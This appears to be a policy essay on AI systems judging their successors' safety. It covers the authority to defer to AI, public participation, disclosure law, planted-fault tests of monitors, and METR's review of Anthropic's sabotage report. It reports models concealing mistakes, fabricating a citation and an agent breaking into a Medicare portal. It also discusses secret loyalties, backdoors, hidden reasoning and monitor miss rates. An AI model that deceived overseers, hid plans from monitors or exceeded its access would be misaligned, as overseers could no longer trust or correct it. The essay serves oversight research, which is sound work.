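A secret loyalty would make the problem harder to see. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) defines it as a property that makes a model covertly advance the interests of a particular person or group while seeming to work normally. Such a model could answer nearly every safety question honestly and slant only the few answers that affected that person or group. If it helped to train and review its successor, it might pass the loyalty on.

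Evidence that this could happen is still limited. *AI Integrity* (2026) treats basic backdoors, in which a trigger phrase sets off harmful behavior, as already feasible, and distinguishes them from sophisticated secret loyalties. Researchers have built test models with narrow loyalties and found the loyalties hard to detect, but this doesn't show that any developer has put one in a product.

Giving the decision to another body may only change who is tempted to abuse it. A government with sole power to approve AI systems might want one that is loyal to the people in office. This is a good argument against giving any single body, public or private, complete control. Hadshar favors giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems so that each can check the others.

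This objection has the least direct evidence of the four. It is also the hardest for a company to answer through its own procedures, because the person who ordered the loyalty might also sign the safety report. Staff who investigated would be investigating their employer, perhaps with tools that had the same loyalty. An outside inspector who could examine the training records would make the plan riskier for whoever ordered it, even if the inspector could not stop a release.

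## What would give anyone the right to decide, and what part could the public have?

An inspector who could stop a release would have power over other people too, including customers who want the model and investors who paid for it. Anyone who takes the decision away from the company needs a right to make it, and being careful or well informed may not give them that right.

Whether an AI system's safety judgments are reliable enough to act on is a separate question from who is entitled to act on them when strangers bear part of the risk. A parliament, for example, could be entitled to decide and still misjudge how reliable the system is.

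### Whether the system is good enough

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) study reliability in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They consider a person who must choose whether to let an AI decide for her without being sure how accurate its beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, or what situations it will get into once it acts.

Suppose first that the two share the same values. She "totally trusts" the AI if, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

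E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

Here E(X) is the AI's estimate of X and E_π is her own expectation of X. In words, whenever she learns that the AI expects X to be at least t, she comes to expect the same. She should be willing to hand over every possible decision if and only if she trusts the AI in this way. If the AI's values may differ from hers, handing over everything also requires near-perfect alignment.

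Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. In an example adapted slightly from the paper, a woman has no idea whether it will rain. Someone will offer her a ticket that pays a dollar if it does, at a price she doesn't yet know. She believes that an AI forecaster's estimates are far too close to 50%, giving a 60% chance when rain is certain and 40% when it is certain to stay dry. On average, she does no worse by letting it decide whether to buy than by choosing without its forecast. At 50 cents, it buys only when rain is coming. But at 90 cents it turns down the ticket even when she could infer from its 60% forecast that rain was certain. At most prices she would do better to see the forecast and choose for herself.

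This is why a deference decision needs a stated range.

However, this calculation has only one decision-maker, with one set of values. The executive would count the company's profits, while a nurse in Brisbane who owns no shares would count the risk to herself and perhaps some benefit to her patients. Both could reason faultlessly from the same evidence and reach opposite answers, and the mathematics doesn't determine whose answer should prevail.

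### Consent

One traditional answer is that a right to decide for other people comes from their agreement. Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, defends a version that goes back to John Locke. Justifying a state means showing that it is a good thing to have. A state's legitimacy is its exclusive right to impose duties on particular people and enforce them, and for Locke this right depends on those people's actual consent. Simmons compares states to businesses. An insurance company may be efficient, charitable and cheap, but that doesn't entitle it to enroll people who don't want a policy.

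By the same reasoning, a long record of accurate safety reports would help justify relying on the AI system, but it would give the company no rights over people who never agreed. The company could reply that it isn't a state and gives the public no orders, but releasing a model that might harm outsiders changes their situation. Locke allowed people to set up a political society without asking their neighbors because doing so left the neighbors as they were.

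Requiring consent from everyone a model might harm is too strict, because nobody could obtain it. If one refusal were enough to block a risk, no airliner could fly over a town. Simmons accepts a similar result for governments, since he thinks their claims over people who haven't consented can't be justified. Most people would rather give up the strict consent rule than reject most of government.

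Simmons contrasts Locke with Immanuel Kant, who thought that people living side by side must accept common laws whether or not they want to, because nobody's rights are secure without them. Simmons objects that this doesn't explain why anyone owes obedience to one particular state. Although Kant's argument doesn't settle who should write the common rule, it still applies rather well to developers, because without one the most optimistic developer sets the level of risk for everyone.

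### Expertise

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz grounds authority in its usefulness to the people who follow it. His paper *The Problem of Authority* calls this the service conception. An authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by using their own judgment, in matters where getting it right is more important than deciding for oneself. For example, a ship's captain obeys a harbor pilot because the pilot knows the sandbanks and the captain already wants to avoid them.

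The executive already has reason not to release a dangerous model. If she would make fewer mistakes by following the AI's reports than by reading the evidence herself, Raz's test favors following them. But the nurse in Brisbane isn't following anybody's guidance, so the AI's usefulness to the executive gives neither of them authority over her. Critics have long complained that Raz overlooks a special bond between rulers and the people they rule, and *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that his test is inadequate for political authorities.

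Viehoff (2016) adds in *Authority and Expertise* that an expert's superior judgment justifies obeying her only if people can identify her reliably enough. If finding the right expert is as difficult as answering the original question, deferring doesn't help. This condition is hard to meet even inside the company. Suppose the executive misjudges 10% of successor models on her own, while a good AI reviewer would misjudge 4% and a bad one that looks just as good would misjudge 40%. Deferring reduces her errors only if the chance that she has picked a good reviewer is above five in six.

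The political philosopher David Estlund argues that expertise alone doesn't give anyone the right to rule. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". His example is the doctor, whose right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. In politics, where most people have never consented, Estlund requires a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. He doesn't count some views as reasonable, such as the belief that one race should rule the others. But reasonable people can doubt that somebody is an expert even when she is, and he thinks such doubts defeat her claim to rule. People can reasonably doubt that an AI system can judge its successor, since specialists disagree about it too.

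The economist Bryan Caplan replied to Estlund in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a better reason than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's defense of democracy was close to circular. Caplan has a point about circularity, because whoever decides which views count as reasonable has a good deal of power over the result. But his first objection holds only if the claim to know best is true. When a developer makes that claim, its truth is what is in dispute, and the developer profits if others accept it.

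Expertise can still have a large role. Viehoff distinguishes a duty to obey people because they are experts from choosing experts to fill an office whose authority has another source. A legislature could create a safety inspectorate, staff it with the best specialists available and even let it use AI reviewers. Companies would then have to obey the inspectorate because of its office, even if a more capable reviewer existed elsewhere.

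### Procedure, results and explanation

If authority doesn't come from being right, it might come from a procedure, but Estlund points out that the procedure must be more than fair. Flipping a coin is fair, and nobody would accept laws made that way. His model is the jury. A jailer who thinks the jury wrongly convicted a prisoner still must not free him, because trials tend to find the truth and people with very different outlooks can see that they do.

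A public body that heard evidence, questioned the developer and let opponents argue could give its ruling on an AI system some of this authority, even if the ruling turned out to be wrong. The comparison is weaker when mistakes can't be undone. An appeal court can release a wrongly convicted prisoner, but it may be impossible to recall a model that has spread across the internet.

Estlund also explains how such a body could have authority over people who never agreed to it. He argues that if it would be wrong to refuse consent to a decent system of justice, people who refuse are still under its authority. He limits this argument to authority and excludes coercion and other "invasive actions". A surgeon, for example, may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the refusal is foolish. A developer might use the same argument to claim that the public would be wrong to refuse a small risk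 for the sake of new medicines, but exposing people to danger seems closer to operating on them without consent than to having authority over them.

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from decisions reflecting what people want, from output legitimacy, which comes from decisions serving them well. Central banks rely heavily on output legitimacy, because voters don't set interest rates but are affected by inflation. A developer whose products cured diseases and harmed nobody could claim some output legitimacy too. The claim would be much weaker on the day of release, when the company has only a forecast of the results. Central banks also have a legal mandate, which a legislature can change if the results are poor.

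In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI, argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to tell whether those with power over them are using it legitimately and with proper authority. The powerful therefore have to explain their decisions, including the computer systems behind them. An executive who could say only that the AI had found the successor safe would fail this requirement even if the AI were right. She would have to explain who allowed the company to rely on the AI, for which questions, and what evidence showed that it was good at them, though she wouldn't have to explain every number inside the model.

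### A reliable system that nobody outside approved

Suppose the AI system is better than any human reviewer, but only the company's executives approved relying on it. On Raz's account the executives would be right to follow it, and on Scharpf's the good results would count in the company's favor. Simmons would still object that nobody at risk had consented, and Estlund that the decision wasn't made through an acceptable public procedure. For Lazar, the decision's legitimacy would depend partly on whether outsiders could find out what the executives had done.

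Suppose a legislature approved a system after proper hearings, but the system made worse safety decisions than the company's own engineers. The law could still have some authority on Estlund's account. On Raz's, the engineers would have reason to doubt that authority, at least where following the law made their decisions less safe.

A mistake is easier to correct in the second case, because a legislature that finds it has chosen badly can change the law. In the first, outsiders depend on the executives to notice if the system gets worse and to admit it. So even people who care only about results have a practical reason to require outside authorization. That reason is much weaker for low-stakes uses inside the company, where a mistake costs the company some money and hardly affects anyone else.

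### Questions of fact and questions of value

Whether a model is "safe enough" is partly a question of fact and partly a question of value. How likely it is to help someone build a weapon is a factual question, even if it is hard to answer, but how much of that danger is worth accepting, and for whose benefit, is a value judgment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to make such a judgment in 1986, when it set safety goals for power plants. One goal was that a plant's accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbor's risk of sudden death from all other accidents. Engineers can estimate whether a reactor meets that limit, but the commission could not have determined by measurement whether the limit should be 0.1% or 1%.

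The two kinds of question are hard to separate in practice. Suppose an AI reviewer scores transcripts for deception from 0 to 100, and the safety report counts only transcripts that score above 80. A lower cutoff would catch more deception but raise more false alarms. Whoever picked 80 made a value judgment about which mistake is worse, but the executive sees only a statement that the reviewer found three deceptive transcripts. If people are to decide the value questions, they need to see the cutoffs as well as the totals.

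Redwood Research would defer to AI systems on managing risk but keep people in control of long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how Earth should be governed. That is sensible for decisions that can wait. But Redwood suggests that the systems might gain time for safety work by coordinating with foreign adversaries or sabotaging them, and by advocating for policy. Sabotaging another country is a grave political decision even if its purpose is to reduce risk. Some of the most contested value questions could therefore come up early, among the decisions that Redwood would leave to AI.

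In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) would give AI systems most high-stakes moral decisions as well. The author, who writes under a pen name, was a visiting scholar at the research organization Forethought, which shared the essay as a personal guest post. The essay argues that AI systems could become wiser, more virtuous and much faster than people, and that every past society has made terrible moral mistakes. The handoff would come only after strong evidence that the systems are aligned, have stable preferences, are skilled at philosophy and have succeeded with smaller decisions. The author says current systems lack stable preferences.

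The essay responds to the worry about disenfranchisement with three arguments. The first is that future digital minds might vastly outnumber people and have interests of their own. The second is that humans could keep control of the solar system while AI systems directed the use of more distant resources. The third is that democratic participation may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions, since researchers don't poll uninformed people before developing cancer treatments.

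The cancer example doesn't fully support the essay's argument, because patients can refuse treatments they didn't design, and elected governments decide who may license them. The essay also compares handoff to electing representatives, but voters can remove representatives, while a handoff that included the legal system might be impossible to reverse. The proposed checks are also doubtful. They include asking professional philosophers whether an AI surpasses the best humans at philosophy and, if they say it does, asking the AI whether its values are objectively right. Philosophers disagree about nearly every important moral question, so their verdict would not be widely acceptable in Estlund's sense. The argument from past mistakes is stronger, but it supports taking AI advice on moral questions at least as well as it supports handing over the decision.

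### How the public could take part

Legislatures are the obvious channel for the public. They can bind companies that don't want to cooperate and pay for experts to check the evidence, and voters can remove legislators if they dislike the result. A statute could name the safety judgments that AI systems may make without independent human review and have the permission expire after a year. But people vote on many issues at once, so a vote for a legislator is weak evidence of how much AI risk the voter would accept.

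A citizens' assembly can ask about that directly. Organizers choose members by lottery to roughly match the makeup of the population, and the members hear experts, discuss the issue and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. It recommended ending the constitutional ban, and about two thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the following year. Belgium convened a panel of 60 people on AI in 2024.

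Ireland's assembly was influential because parliament took up its proposals and voters made the final decision. In France, President Macron promised in 2019 to pass on the proposals of a 150-person climate assembly "without filter", but the government then weakened or dropped many of them. An assembly on AI would need a commitment that the legislature will at least vote on its recommendations. It would be well suited to considering how much risk is tolerable or which decisions should stay with people, but not to judging whether a particular test detects deception.

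Developers have also consulted the public themselves. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The project, Collective Constitutional AI, collected 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting "constitution". About half of the ideas in the public's version overlapped with the company's own, but the public's version put more weight on impartiality and accessibility.

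The lasting effect on Anthropic's products was small. In March 2024 the company said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution behind its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a new, much longer constitution, which its staff had written with comments from outside experts. In 2025 OpenAI compared its rules for model behavior with the views of more than 1,000 people and adopted some changes.

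These exercises showed that ordinary people can produce rules that a developer can use. But they covered only how a chatbot should behave, not whether to release it or who should check it. The companies chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt. Such a consultation can improve a product, but it doesn't authorize the company to take risks with other people's safety.

### What surveys show

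American surveys suggest that few people want to leave AI safety to the companies. In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts, and it published a comparison in April 2025. Among the public, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. The experts were slightly less skeptical, at 55% and 53%.

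Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 US adults in April and May 2025. Given two options, 80% chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Asked who should test AI systems for safety, 72% favored independent experts.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported in October 2025 that 64% of 2,000 US adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who would accept the technology under those conditions with people who would ban it, so it is a poor guide to what either group would approve.

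The surveys asked about AI in general, so we can't tell from them whether people who want independent experts to do the testing would mind if those experts used AI. A favorable poll also wouldn't establish a right to decide. Many social scientists, following Max Weber, call a regime legitimate if its subjects believe that it is, and Simmons objects that a state could then acquire a right to rule by indoctrinating them. Similarly, a company could not earn the right to endanger people by running a good advertising campaign. But polls are decent evidence against a developer's claim that the public has already accepted the risk.

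### Knowledge, time and borders

The usual objection to public involvement is that most people know too little about AI. Estlund offers a partial reply. Voters do badly on political quizzes, but parents also do badly on quizzes about raising children, and that doesn't show they are bad parents. Jurors learn what they need from witnesses. This reply is strongest for the value questions and the choice of institutions. On technical questions, Viehoff's condition applies to the public too, since citizens who can't identify a reliable AI system may also struggle to identify a reliable expert on AI. This is a reason to give specialists the technical work under a public mandate and let rival specialists challenge them.

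Time is a more serious problem. Ireland's assembly took about five months over one subject, and Redwood's hopeful scenario for deferring to AI allows perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers. No assembly could rule on each release at that speed. It wouldn't need to if the public decided in advance which judgments AI systems may make, at what level of risk, and who may call a halt. One decision to defer covers many releases, so it can take longer than a decision about any single release. If conditions changed too fast for the rules, officials could stop a release first and consult the public afterwards. Stopping would have drawbacks, but it would usually be easier to undo than a release.

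There is currently no full answer to the lack of a common jurisdiction. An American law could authorize an American company on behalf of American voters, but the Australians whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent broke into would have no vote on it. Simmons allows that legitimacy can hold for some people and not for others, and one country's approval would be partial in this sense. International assemblies exist on a small scale. In 2021 organizers chose 100 people by lottery from around the world for a Global Assembly on the climate, but no government had to follow its advice. Until countries agree on something stronger, a national legislature could at least make its approval depend on how a developer treats people abroad, for example by requiring the developer to warn foreign victims of a breach as quickly as domestic ones.

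## What should a company disclose when its safety conclusions come from AI?

A legislature could set conditions like that only if it knew how developers reach their safety conclusions. California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules requiring large developers to report on the dangers of their models. The rules cover the risks in some detail but barely address whether a person or an AI system assessed those risks.

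### What the rules require now

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

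When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and their results. The developer has to disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved, but there is no similar requirement for AI. The executive in the earlier example could publish an accurate summary of the current model's report on its successor without mentioning that a model wrote the report. SB 53 does forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. It does not specify whether repeating an AI system's unchecked conclusion is reasonable.

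Under SB 53, a company that uses a new model only internally doesn't have to publish a report on it, because the law counts a model as deployed only when third parties can use it. Large developers must, however, send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They send these summaries every three months by default, but can set another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, and the company doesn't have to tell officials who or what made the assessment.

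Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the bar as high, covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have materialized. The statute also covers one other case, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show materially increased catastrophic risk. An AI reviewer that deliberately hid its successor's faults might qualify, but one that overlooked them would not, even though the executive would be just as badly informed.

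New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They commit to giving the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a safety and security report on each of their most capable models by the time it goes on the European market. The report has to describe how the model has been used, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Of all the provisions in the three sets of rules, this one comes closest to covering safety evidence produced by AI. But while the current model's report would record that the model evaluates its successors, a successor's report wouldn't clearly have to record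 that an AI had evaluated it. The public sees at most a summary, and a model that a company uses only for its own research may never need a report.

Pistillo and colleagues conclude that existing and proposed rules mostly do not require specific information about handoff. A small amendment requiring SB 53's transparency report to state the extent of AI involvement, alongside that of third-party evaluators, would help a good deal, because the executive could no longer leave it out.

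### What companies volunteer

Some developers already disclose more than the rules require. In the system card it published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic said it had used the model to debug the software for the model's own evaluations and to analyze the results. Anthropic recognized that a misaligned model could use this role to influence its own tests, but didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. Pistillo and colleagues cite this card, along with those for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, as evidence that AI agents create test data and environments and then summarize, filter and analyze the findings.

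A general statement that AI helped is useful, but readers can't tell from it which conclusions depend on the AI's work. Little depends on a model that fixed a formatting error in a test, but the main result might depend on one that decided which failed runs to discard as software faults.

Anthropic was more specific about monitoring in its August 2026 risk report. Besides the automated filtering of flagged transcripts, it disclosed that human reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript being created. OpenAI has concentrated on incidents. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that in September the company disclosed six cases from the previous six months of models misbehaving, including by concealing mistakes and fabricating a citation. Both faults would be especially harmful in a model that writes safety reports.

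Investors have received some of this information too. In the November stock-offering document where it mentioned human approval of "certain decisions", Anthropic also said it might soon meet its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Companies have good reason to be careful in such documents, because investors can sue over misleading ones. But Anthropic wrote only that it was considering requiring this approval, so it could drop the idea without breaking a promise.

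Voluntary figures are also hard to compare. Anthropic publishes the share of its research at each level of automation, while OpenAI publishes how often its agents succeed at each type of task. Companies also differ in what they call recursive self-improvement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some apply the term to any AI feedback on improving a model, and others only to a fully autonomous process. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting on how much research AI does, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas.

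### Planting faults to test the reviewers

Pistillo and colleagues want CAISSI, a US government standards center, to set up a task force that would quickly write a common standard. Under their first proposed measure, testers would hide deliberate faults, such as a code change containing a backdoor, among the real work of AI agents. The company would report the share of these faults that got past both its AI monitors and its human reviewers.

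Other industries already run tests in which the testers know the right answer. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport X-ray screens to see whether officers notice them. American clinical laboratories must analyze samples whose contents only the testers know, and they face sanctions if they refuse.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a miss. In a hypothetical test with 200 planted faults, the monitors flag 180. People reviewing those flags wrongly dismiss 30 as false alarms, but they also find two of the 20 faults that the monitors missed.

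| | Monitors flagged it | Monitors missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recognized the fault | 150 | 2 | 152 |
| People did not | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Neither the monitors nor the people noticed 18 of the faults, a miss rate of 9%. But the 30 dismissed faults would also have stayed in the company's systems. Counting them as misses raises the total to 48 and the rate to 24%.

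Pistillo and colleagues define their proxy as the share of faults that neither monitors nor people identify, which gives 9%. They say it is meant to include the failures of human reviewers, which suggests 24%. The higher figure is the better headline because it counts every fault that nobody would have fixed. The lower one can hide a complete absence of human review, because it would still be 9% if nobody had opened any of the 180 flags, as long as someone happened to find the same two unflagged faults. This matters at a company like Anthropic, where people read about one flagged transcript in 2,000.

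A company could also improve the lower figure by making its monitors flag almost everything. Reviewers would then face many false alarms, and would probably dismiss more real faults along with them. Publishing the whole table and the number of false alarms would reveal this and take almost no extra work.

Even if a company honestly reports that its reviewers missed 24% of 200 planted faults, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 19% to 30%. Reviewers who suspect a test may also do better than usual, as with the flawed proposals. Planted faults such as backdoors are wrong by design, while the worst flaw in a safety report may be a danger that nobody thought to test for. The miss rate is therefore better evidence about how a company checks its agents' work than about whether its final alignment judgments are sound.

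### How fast people respond

Catching a fault does little good if nobody acts on it. Pistillo and colleagues' second measure adds up three delays: from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a fix. OpenAI disclosed these times for one incident in September. Its monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

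Most of the delay came after a person had started looking. A single total would have hidden this, so companies should report the three delays separately. They should also report how many cases remain open, because an average over fixed faults leaves those cases out.

Pistillo and colleagues think governments could treat a lengthening review delay as a sign that reviewers are overwhelmed. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could handle only 50 a week, clearing them would take nearly two years. This example is weaker than it looks, because another 5,000 flags would add only 5% to what Anthropic's automated filters already handle each week, and 50 is the number of transcripts people currently read each week, not the most they could read in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report how many cases AI systems close without a person, which would be more informative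 than the delay.

The delays are informative only alongside the miss rate, because reviewers can easily look fast by dismissing real faults as false alarms. In the hypothetical test, the reviewers might have an excellent average delay even though they dismissed 30 real faults.

### What the agents may do on their own

One measure of how far AI agents set the direction of research is the level of automation for each type of task, on the Epoch AI scale that Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes sorting the tasks with a catalog modeled on O\*NET, the US government's database of what people do in their jobs.

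Pistillo and colleagues want figures for each task because a company-wide average can hide a line of research that AI already runs from beginning to end. Suppose a developer has ten equally large research projects, and AI leads all the work in two of them and 7.5% of the work in each of the other eight. The average is 26%, the same as Anthropic's figure for August. The average would also be 26% if AI led 26% of the work in every project, but only in the first case could a project go badly wrong without a person being closely involved in any of it. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to mark every project that AI runs from beginning to end.

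The other measure is what the agents may use, above all how much computing power they can assign to experiments without approval. An agent that tries to make code run faster on AI chips can do limited damage, but one that can start training runs and change the evaluations could affect both how the successor turns out and how the company judges it. It would be useful to know whether the executive's AI reviewer had that kind of access to the model it was reviewing.

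The last group of measures concerns the reserved decisions described earlier. A company would publish a list of them, the results of the tests with flawed proposals, and a report of any breach. The list has to come first, because a company that reserves no decisions has no breach to report. A list shared by all companies would also stop them from reserving only decisions that no agent is likely to make. Epoch AI's catalog is not enough for this purpose because it omits relaxing the monitoring of agents, though it includes choosing the next experiment and committing large amounts of computing power.

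### Two other sets of proposals

The earlier *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) is more neutral about automation itself. It proposes 14 metrics and leaves open whether automation makes oversight better or worse. It defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Agents widen this gap if they produce more work with more errors, but they also leave detailed logs and can free researchers to check things, which could narrow it. A company with more capacity for oversight might still choose to use it to build more capable models.

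Several of their metrics resemble Pistillo and colleagues'. They too would test whether a company's oversight catches an AI system told to sabotage research. They would also measure how much of the company's past real work turned out to be defective at each level of human supervision. This second method uses real faults instead of planted ones, but it counts only the faults that someone eventually found, so a company with poor reviewers might find few defects and look safe. The two methods work best together, because testers know how many faults were planted.

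Chan and colleagues also propose a measure that applies more directly to the executive's decision. They would survey staff each time the company makes a high-stakes choice, such as a deployment, about how AI was involved and how much people oversaw it. Pistillo and colleagues' measures mostly describe the company as a whole, so a reader could know the miss rate and the automation levels without knowing whether a model wrote the safety report for the latest release.

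California may turn some of these ideas into law. On 16 November 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency completed *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of recommendations to the governor. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Pistillo and colleagues note that the agency also recommended mandatory reporting similar to Anthropic's automation levels. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) says independent testing would cover training and development as well as deployment, so checks would begin before SB 53 requires a public report.

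California's computing figure would show the scale of automation, whereas the figure Pistillo and colleagues want would show how much control people have given up. A company could spend half its computing power on automated research and still require human approval for every experiment, or spend a tenth and let the agents choose freely. None of the recommendations is binding until the legislature acts.

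Disclosing more numbers also wouldn't settle how anyone should respond to them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its published metrics would trigger limits, and that Chan and colleagues don't offer a clear cutoff either. A company could set its own cutoff before running the tests. For instance, it might promise that if more than 10% of planted faults get through, people will repeat the most important tests before anyone signs a release. The company would also have to fix the definition in advance, because in the hypothetical case the promise would apply at 24% but not at 9%.

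### The case against disclosure

The most familiar objection to disclosure is that it would reveal trade secrets. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. These grounds would not normally justify withholding the fact that AI graded the safety tests, which competitors would assume anyway.

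But some of the proposed figures could help rivals, because how a company divides computing power between projects shows its priorities. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect such data confidentially and perhaps combine it into industry-wide totals. Totals give limited protection in an industry with so few large companies. If three report, each can subtract its own figure and learn the sum for the other two.

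Publication could also help attackers. If a company published a table showing that reviewers miss 5% of crude backdoors but 60% of subtly altered test results, an intruder would know to try altering test results. The table might also end up in the training data of later models, which could then learn where oversight is weak. A company can avoid most of this danger by publishing the overall miss rate and giving the breakdown only to officials.

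Gaming is a more serious problem because companies would choose which faults to plant, grade the results and write the summary. A developer could pick easy ones or warn its reviewers that a test was coming. Publishing several related figures makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, so somebody outside the company should at least choose the faults.

Preparing disclosures can take up reviewers' time, which is scarce. If people read 50 transcripts a week, they get through about 650 in three months. The 180 flagged faults from the hypothetical test would add more than a quarter to that load, and so many obvious planted faults might reveal the test. A company could hire more reviewers or spread the test over a year. Chan and colleagues consider surveys on high-stakes decisions and lists of what AI systems may do among the easiest measures to start with. If a company has AI write its disclosures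 too, it should say so.

### Public or confidential

Confidential reports to government can contain more detail, and companies may be more candid in them. But people outside government can't tell whether officials have read the reports or acted on them. Public reports let independent researchers find mistakes and let customers and employees hold a company to its promises, although companies have more reason to make these reports flattering. Some items could be reported publicly and others confidentially.

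| What the company would disclose | Closest metric in Chan and colleagues | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in each safety conclusion | AI use in high-stakes decisions | The public |
| Share of planted faults missed | Tests of oversight against sabotage | The public for the total, officials for the breakdown |
| Delays from action to fix | None | The public |
| Level of automation by task | Staff surveys on AI use | The public |
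| Computing power that agents control | Distribution of computing power | Officials |
| Decisions reserved for people | Lists of AI permissions | The public |
| Breaches of those limits | Incidents of AI subversion | Officials at once, the public after a fix |

The first item matters most for deference, and it could fit on one page. For each conclusion in a safety report, the company would name the models that designed, ran, graded or summarized the tests, and say whether any of them was closely related to the model under review. It would also list what people had checked without relying on those models. Chan and colleagues propose that data on AI use in high-stakes decisions go to governments in confidence, which makes sense for detailed survey answers. A one-page statement reveals much less, and people who bear the risk have a strong claim to know whether anyone judged that risk independently.

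Confidential reporting works only if officials can check what they receive. SB 53's regular filings on internal use are summaries written by the company, or perhaps by its models, and officials currently have to take the company's account largely on trust. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the California agency's recommendations, under which independent verifiers with access to the models would give regulators their unredacted findings. Officials could then compare those findings with the company's account.

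## What have outside reviews of AI companies' safety claims achieved so far?

California's verifiers don't exist yet, but METR already does similar work by agreement with the companies. Since October 2025 it has published five reviews of safety arguments that Anthropic wrote about its own models, usually after seeing evidence that Anthropic had not made public. METR has also tested companies' monitoring systems, investigated an attack by AI agents and measured how fast Anthropic's research is progressing.

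### The pilot report of October 2025

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The authors work at Anthropic and wrote the report as practice for duties that the company's policy might later impose. The report considered nine kinds of sabotage, including deliberately poor work on safety research and poisoning the training data of future models. A model that reviews its own successor would have opportunities for both.

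METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. A small METR team received the full draft, an internal Anthropic critique of it and samples of test data, and could ask staff questions. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalized the model for writing out suspicious reasoning. Many models work through a problem in written steps, called a chain of thought, which people or monitors can read for signs of a bad plan. A model penalized for writing down such plans may learn to stop writing them down while still pursuing them.

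Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on these written steps was negligible. METR asked for details, which led the company to check again. It found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. The first answer could well have been an honest mistake, since a company can be wrong about its own training history.

METR had less success in checking other answers. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's responses, but it completed only one interview before publication, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. Parts of the review therefore relied on Anthropic's unverified statements.

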